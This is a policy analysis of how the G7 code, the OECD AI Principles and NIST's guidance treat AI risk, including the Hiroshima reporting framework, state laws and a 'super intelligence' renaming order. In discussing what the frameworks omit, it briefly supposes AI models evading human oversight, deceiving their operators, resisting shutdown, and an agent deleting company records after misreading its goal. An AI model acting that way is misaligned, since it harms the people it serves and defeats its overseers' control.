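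Other bodies didn't think they had to choose between evidence and precaution either. The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit noted the importance of gathering more data on highly independent models "at the same time as" they acknowledged the need to prevent misalignment. They also wanted "empirically grounded, proactive measures" for capabilities that could lead to severe risks. This is a bit of a diplomatic compromise, but a sensible one, because a developer who records every case in which a model gets round a restriction is both taking a precaution and collecting the missing data.

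The rule doesn't explain why the G7 and the OECD left ideas out, because neither had such a rule. The G7 told developers in 2023 to look for self-replication, when the danger was still hypothetical, and the OECD's override clause covers systems that only "risk" causing harm.

### A job for the safety institutes

By the spring of 2024, governments had several kinds of AI institution and could give each a different task. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on a separate declaration (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions the G7 code, the companies' commitments and the new AI safety institutes close together. The ministers then affirmed the "unique role" of these institutes, which would share test data and work together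 on guidelines for safety testing. If tasks were divided this way, the OECD and NIST could leave the severe risks to specialists.

The G7 could not have left loss of control to the UK's institute, because the institute came out of the Bletchley summit and did not exist when the G7 published its code. The OECD mentioned the institute in its 2024 report but did not suggest leaving loss of control to it. Instead, it cited the summit's discussion as a reason to add to its own principles.

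The explanation fits NIST best, because the US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST and released its first draft on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, on the same day as the profile.

In that draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to begin with *threat profiles*. Each one combines a capability, a person or group who might exploit it, and the harmful task they might carry out, such as a small criminal gang using a model's programming skill to write ransomware. The developer estimates how much the model would help compared with the tools the gang already has, and how often such gangs might try. Before training a new model, the developer also predicts its capabilities by comparing it with similar models already tested.

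Practice 2.1 covers the step that NIST left out of its profile. The developer should "identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable" and set a threshold for every threat profile. It should also plan to change how it develops or releases the model if the risk gets that high before the safeguards are ready. So NIST did divide the work on misuse thresholds between the two documents, and a developer who read both would have had most of what the Seoul commitments call for.

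But these thresholds are softer than the companies' own. The institute advised developers to weigh a model's benefits when they set a threshold, and to revise it if the expected benefits increase. A company that expects its next model to be very useful could raise the threshold just when the model is about to exceed it. Weighing benefits is reasonable, since a model that helps to find vaccines may justify some risk, but a threshold that changes with the expected benefits is hard to enforce, even for a company that means to keep it.

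### Why the misuse guidance doesn't cover misalignment

Neither draft of AI 800-1 covers misalignment, because its method depends on deliberate misuse. It bases its thresholds on threat profiles, and each profile requires a malicious person. The analysis would therefore leave out an agent that deletes a company's records because it has misunderstood its goal.

Both drafts quote the executive order's full definition of a dual-use model, including the part about evading human oversight, so the institute knew about the problem of control. The first draft's list of ways to misuse a model also includes using it to "aid deception and obfuscation". The words "deception" and "obfuscation" come from the order, which used them to describe how a model could escape control, but the draft uses them for something a person does with a model's help. The second draft, from January 2025, leaves this item out.

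In other respects the U.S. AI Safety Institute expanded the second draft. It added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, and described what cloud providers, app stores and others can do. It also clarified that the guidance concerns only *marginal risk*, the danger that a model adds to what people could do without it. The institute was more explicit about excluding misalignment, stating in a footnote that the document "does not cover risks from accidental AI harms to public safety".

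The January 2025 version was a draft for a second round of public comment. Secondary accounts conflict on whether NIST ever finalized it. A final version would have closed the gap only if NIST had widened the scope beyond misuse.

For risks outside its scope, the first draft of AI 800-1, NIST's guidance on misuse, refers readers to NIST's 2023 framework and the generative AI profile. A reader who turned to the profile for advice on misaligned goals would find only an entry about people who trust chatbots too much.

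### Should a general framework repeat specialist ones?

The best defence of the OECD and NIST is that a general text doesn't have to contain everything. A road safety code can cover brake maintenance without explaining how to transport nuclear waste. If it covered both, most drivers would skip the pages on waste, and the advice there would soon differ from the specialists' own.

The OECD has particular reason to keep its text brief. Its report described the 2019 Recommendation as "sufficiently flexible to stand the test of time", and it won't have to report on the text again for up to five years. A threshold written in May 2024 would have become outdated. The governments that answered the OECD's questionnaire also wanted more specific advice to supplement the Principles, which suggests that they expected the details to appear elsewhere.

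This defence is strong for thresholds and weapons. In Seoul, companies had made promises about thresholds, and the US institute was writing guidance on both. Neither the OECD nor a NIST profile for all kinds of organisation needed to duplicate that work, though either could easily have included a sentence referring frontier developers to it.

The explanation that a subject was left to specialist guidance is much weaker for misalignment, because no such guidance existed in July 2024. The Bletchley and Seoul texts included misalignment as a concern but contained no guidance for developers on handling it. The companies' commitments didn't name it, and NIST's AI 800-1 excluded it. The EU's code covered loss of control in 2025, but only for companies that provide advanced models in the EU.

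The defence doesn't apply to the G7, because its code was the specialist text for developers of the most advanced systems. The OECD and NIST could reasonably have expected it to include the missing ideas.

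## Have they changed what companies and governments do?

The three texts have had their clearest effects in law. European legislators adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, and Texas offers a legal defence to some companies that follow NIST's generative AI profile. The G7 code has led 25 organisations to publish reports on how they manage risk, but there is little evidence that it changed how any of them develops AI.

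### How the Hiroshima reports work

The G7 published its code without a way of finding out who followed it. In March 2024 its ministers agreed to create one with the OECD's help, and in February 2025 the OECD launched the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a questionnaire whose answers it publishes in full. The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mainly from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The sections cover evaluating risks, managing them, public reports on AI systems, internal governance, marking AI content, safety research, and benefits to society.

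The questions in this first version were open-ended. An organisation could write as much as it liked and describe either one model or the whole company. None of the seven headings covers shutting a system down or keeping control of it, and the code leaves out these subjects too.

Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD checks very little. Under its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report, but because it doesn't verify the content, it would have to learn of the problem from someone else, such as a journalist, an employee or a rival.

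### Who reported

By late November 2025 the OECD had received 24 reports, and it now counts 25 in the first round. Of the 24, which Bogen and colleagues list, nine came from Japan and seven from the United States, including reports from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. None came from Britain, France or Italy, which had all agreed to the code as G7 members.

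Meta and xAI, two American developers of frontier models, are not on the list. Nor are any Chinese companies, which the rules exclude. An organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, a related group of governments, or that has signed up to the OECD Principles.

The G7 wrote its code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but the OECD let in almost anyone. For the purposes of reporting, it defined an advanced system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is close to its definition of AI in general. One of the 24 reports is from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. At 14 pages, it is four pages longer than Anthropic's. (Length is a poor guide to content here, because a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents.)

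Governments have been quicker to join than companies, but joining commits a government to much less than a detailed report commits a company to. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members support the G7's work, started with 49 countries and regions in May 2024, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, and has since grown to 57 countries and one region.

### What the reports contain

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. The summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* gives no counts, so it is impossible to tell from it how many organisations use outside testers or protect their model weights. It does indicate roughly how common some practices are:

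| Subject | What the OECD found |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming and similar tests | "many" organisations |
| Capability thresholds | organisations developing "highly capable models" |
| Cybersecurity, such as simulated break-ins and real-time monitoring | widely used |
| Watermarks and other provenance tools | larger firms are trying them out, but adoption is limited |
| Security concerns about AGI | "a small number" are exploring them |

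AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The last row is the closest the summary comes to mentioning loss of control, but it may equally refer to the theft of a very capable model.

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, interviewed people from companies and civil society, and received 110 survey responses, the largest share from researchers. They found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on particular models, and ten did some of both. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use. If a developer reports testing for weapons risks and a telephone company reports testing its chatbot for rudeness, a reader can't tell from this which is more careful.

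### Did the code cause any of this?

When the OECD (2025) released its analysis of the companies' reports, it said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports can't show whether the developers took those steps because of the G7 code of conduct, since they contain companies' own descriptions of their work and there is no earlier round to compare them with.

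The timing suggests that the code mattered little for the largest companies. Of the seven American organisations that reported, six (all but a small research firm) had made voluntary commitments to the White House by September 2023, before the G7 published anything. Those commitments already included red-teaming and watermarking. The code can't be the source of the companies' capability thresholds, because the G7 didn't ask for them. Anthropic had published its first thresholds the month before the code appeared, and sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at the Seoul summit in 2024.

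Laws may also have led companies to change what they do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published and updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Meta and xAI did so without having filed a Hiroshima report in the first round. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

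The best evidence of an effect comes from the participants. Several told the OECD that writing their report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. This is plausible, since a company that has to explain who decides on a release may find that responsibility is unclear. The benefit is modest, though, and probably larger for a company with few procedures than for Google. Other participants described their report as a diplomatic signal, preparation for regulation or reassurance for clients.

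### What large companies acknowledge

A broader study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), shows which risks companies mention without being given a list. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, searching 539 public documents for acknowledgements of 24 risks. A language model sorted the passages, and people checked the results.

Of the largest 100 companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 35% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, a category that a company could meet by mentioning only AI-assisted hacking. Only 4% acknowledged dangerous capabilities and 2% misalignment. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% misalignment. The 15% probably represents two companies. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed and often write about misalignment.

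This pattern resembles the emphasis of the three texts, which all cover bias and barely mention misalignment. But companies may not have learned it from them. Saeri and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that fall on everyone else. For example, a bank that discriminates can expect lawsuits regardless of OECD guidance.

### Are unverified reports worth having?

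Critics argue that voluntary reporting rewards good writing over good practice. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental reporting that found companies sometimes disclose strategically instead of changing what they do. Careless developers can also choose not to report, so an honest company that admits a weakness may look worse than a rival that has published nothing.

Participants made a similar argument against ranking the reports, saying that rankings would penalise honesty. They have a point, but without any comparison a company gains little by doing better than its rivals. Asking every company the same question, such as whether anyone outside the company tests a model before release, would let customers compare companies without an official ranking.

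Bogen and colleagues concede that public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure good risk management. They still see value in it, because it lets companies learn from one another, customers choose between suppliers, and researchers find patterns across an industry. People can also later hold a company to a published statement, even if nobody checks it when it is published.

Saeri and colleagues point to climate reporting, which began with inconsistent voluntary reports. A common framework followed in 2017, and some governments later made reporting compulsory. When Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. The example supports disclosure, but the cuts followed compulsory reporting. Emissions also have a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide, while the risk that a model will deceive its operators has no equivalent.

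In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire, which addresses some of the criticism. The OECD replaced the open questions with structured ones, with separate questions for model developers, companies that build applications, and deployers. It also added questions about AI agents and about systemic risks, with indicative thresholds, and invited organisations to describe situations in which their systems could pose "intolerable" risk. The reporting framework therefore now includes thresholds, although the code it is supposed to monitor has none.

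Saeri and colleagues note that a company still doesn't have to state which risks it faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. It could therefore describe an impressive process without naming any risks. When the new version launched, more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, IT-Online reports. The OECD particularly wanted to attract small and medium-sized firms. Including them will help the OECD learn how AI is spreading through the economy, but it moves the exercise further from the frontier developers for whom the G7 wrote the code. The OECD's next analysis will draw on reports it received by 1 September 2026.

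### NIST's texts in state law

NIST's guidance remains voluntary, but Texas has given companies a legal reason to follow it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars companies from developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

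This is an odd use for the profile. NIST didn't expect any organisation to carry out all 212 actions, so it is unclear what would count as substantial compliance. A court might accept that a company had complied if it followed the suggestions relevant to its product, or it might look for evidence on all twelve risks. The prohibited purposes also have little to do with CBRN weapons, and nothing to do with a model that escapes its developer's control.

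Because the reference is to the latest version, NIST could change the defence without a vote in Texas. If NIST removed the profile's entry on information integrity, for example, companies would have less to comply with.

Colorado's legislators also used NIST's 2023 framework in their 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. As originally passed, the law included a defence for companies that found and corrected a violation while following the framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A company's risk management programme would also have been judged partly against those documents. In 2025, amid disputes over how much of the law to rewrite, the legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to the end of June.

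Such laws give companies an incentive to keep records that match NIST's headings. The laws are too recent for anyone to know whether those companies also build safer systems.

Other organisations have built on NIST's framework. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has written profiles for general-purpose AI and for AI agents. Saeri and colleagues cite these profiles as examples of how people can extend the framework without waiting for NIST.

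### What happened to the order and the institute

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had commissioned the profile, on returning to office in January 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) described the policies his administration had eliminated as "overreaching and harmful". The revocation ended the order's requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, but it didn't withdraw the voluntary profile, which NIST had already published.

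In June 2025 the Commerce Department changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that had drafted the guidance on misuse, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A year later NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that helps with guidelines and standards, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the new name reflects "newly expanded goals", which include innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). The group will continue some of its earlier work, according to FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name*.

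The consortium's six task groups still deal with measurement and evaluation, and people may still be working on safety despite the change of name. But both changes make it less likely that NIST will soon add an entry on misalignment to the profile, because the staff and partners best placed to write one now have other priorities as well.

### Why NIST now writes "super intelligence"

In the autumn of 2026, NIST began using "super intelligence" where it had previously written "artificial intelligence". *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026), a bulletin of 22 October, lists super intelligence beside cybersecurity and privacy as a field of risk management. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine learning systems. The previous edition, from 2025, has the same title but belongs to the "NIST AI" series.

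A reader could easily conclude that NIST had taken up the subject it left out in 2024. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, the kind they most fear losing control of.

NIST writes "SI" instead of "AI" because of an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their reports, websites and other documents that are not statutes. In an IAPP article, *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains that the new term covers exactly the same technologies as the old one, and that agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. When NIST writes about the security of "SI systems", it means AI systems of every kind, including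 spam filters.

The order therefore doesn't alter the generative AI profile, which has the same twelve risks and 212 actions and still omits the evasion of human control. If NIST publishes a new edition under a "super intelligence" title, lawyers in Texas may have to show that it is the latest version of the document that state law cites by its old name, though any court would probably accept that.

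The vocabulary may not last. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" to put before Congress. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, doesn't expect Congress to adopt the term for AI in general. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Several federal departments use both terms, sometimes on the same page.

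For now, the order uses the definition in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress copied almost word for word from the OECD's 2019 Recommendation. American federal documents therefore define "super intelligence" as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for "human-defined objectives". The OECD replaced that wording in 2023. The United States agreed to the change as an OECD member but hasn't updated its own statute.

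### The OECD's definition in European law

The OECD had more success in Europe. The EU's AI Act uses the OECD's wording from November 2023 to define an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives" how to generate outputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives". In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI that uses nearly the whole definition and binds the countries that ratify it.

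The definition determines whether the AI Act applies to a product. A payroll program that only follows tax rules written by its programmers doesn't infer anything in this sense, so its maker can generally ignore the Act. A program that has learned from past applications how to rank job candidates does infer, so its maker has to find out which duties apply.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a more direct effect on binding law than any other part of the three texts. Its influence is easy to establish because the wording is distinctive and the EU set out to match international definitions. But the definition only determines which systems a law covers, and European legislators wrote the duties themselves. The AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, much as the OECD's override clause, 1.4(b), does. This similarity is not evidence of OECD influence, because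 the European Commission proposed the requirement in 2021, three years before the OECD added its clause. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

### Due diligence and the next OECD review

In 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* to help companies apply the revised principles. According to the OECD (2026), the guidance is based on the work of more than 100 representatives of governments, civil society, workers and businesses. Trade unions and business associations also reviewed it. The OECD has aligned the Hiroshima questionnaire with the guidance, so a company can use much of the same work for both.

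Governments requested this kind of practical detail in the 2024 review, but it is still guidance on how a company should look for harm. A frontier developer would need other sources to learn how to test whether a model will resist being switched off.

The OECD also runs an index of countries' progress in implementing the Recommendation, which could give the next review firmer evidence than the few questionnaire replies behind parts of the last one. An index can show that a country has adopted a policy on AI safety, but, as with the Hiroshima reports, it will be hard to tell whether the OECD was the reason.

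The next report to the OECD's Council is due by May 2029. The OECD could amend the clause on overriding AI systems without waiting for that report, as it did with the definition in 2023.
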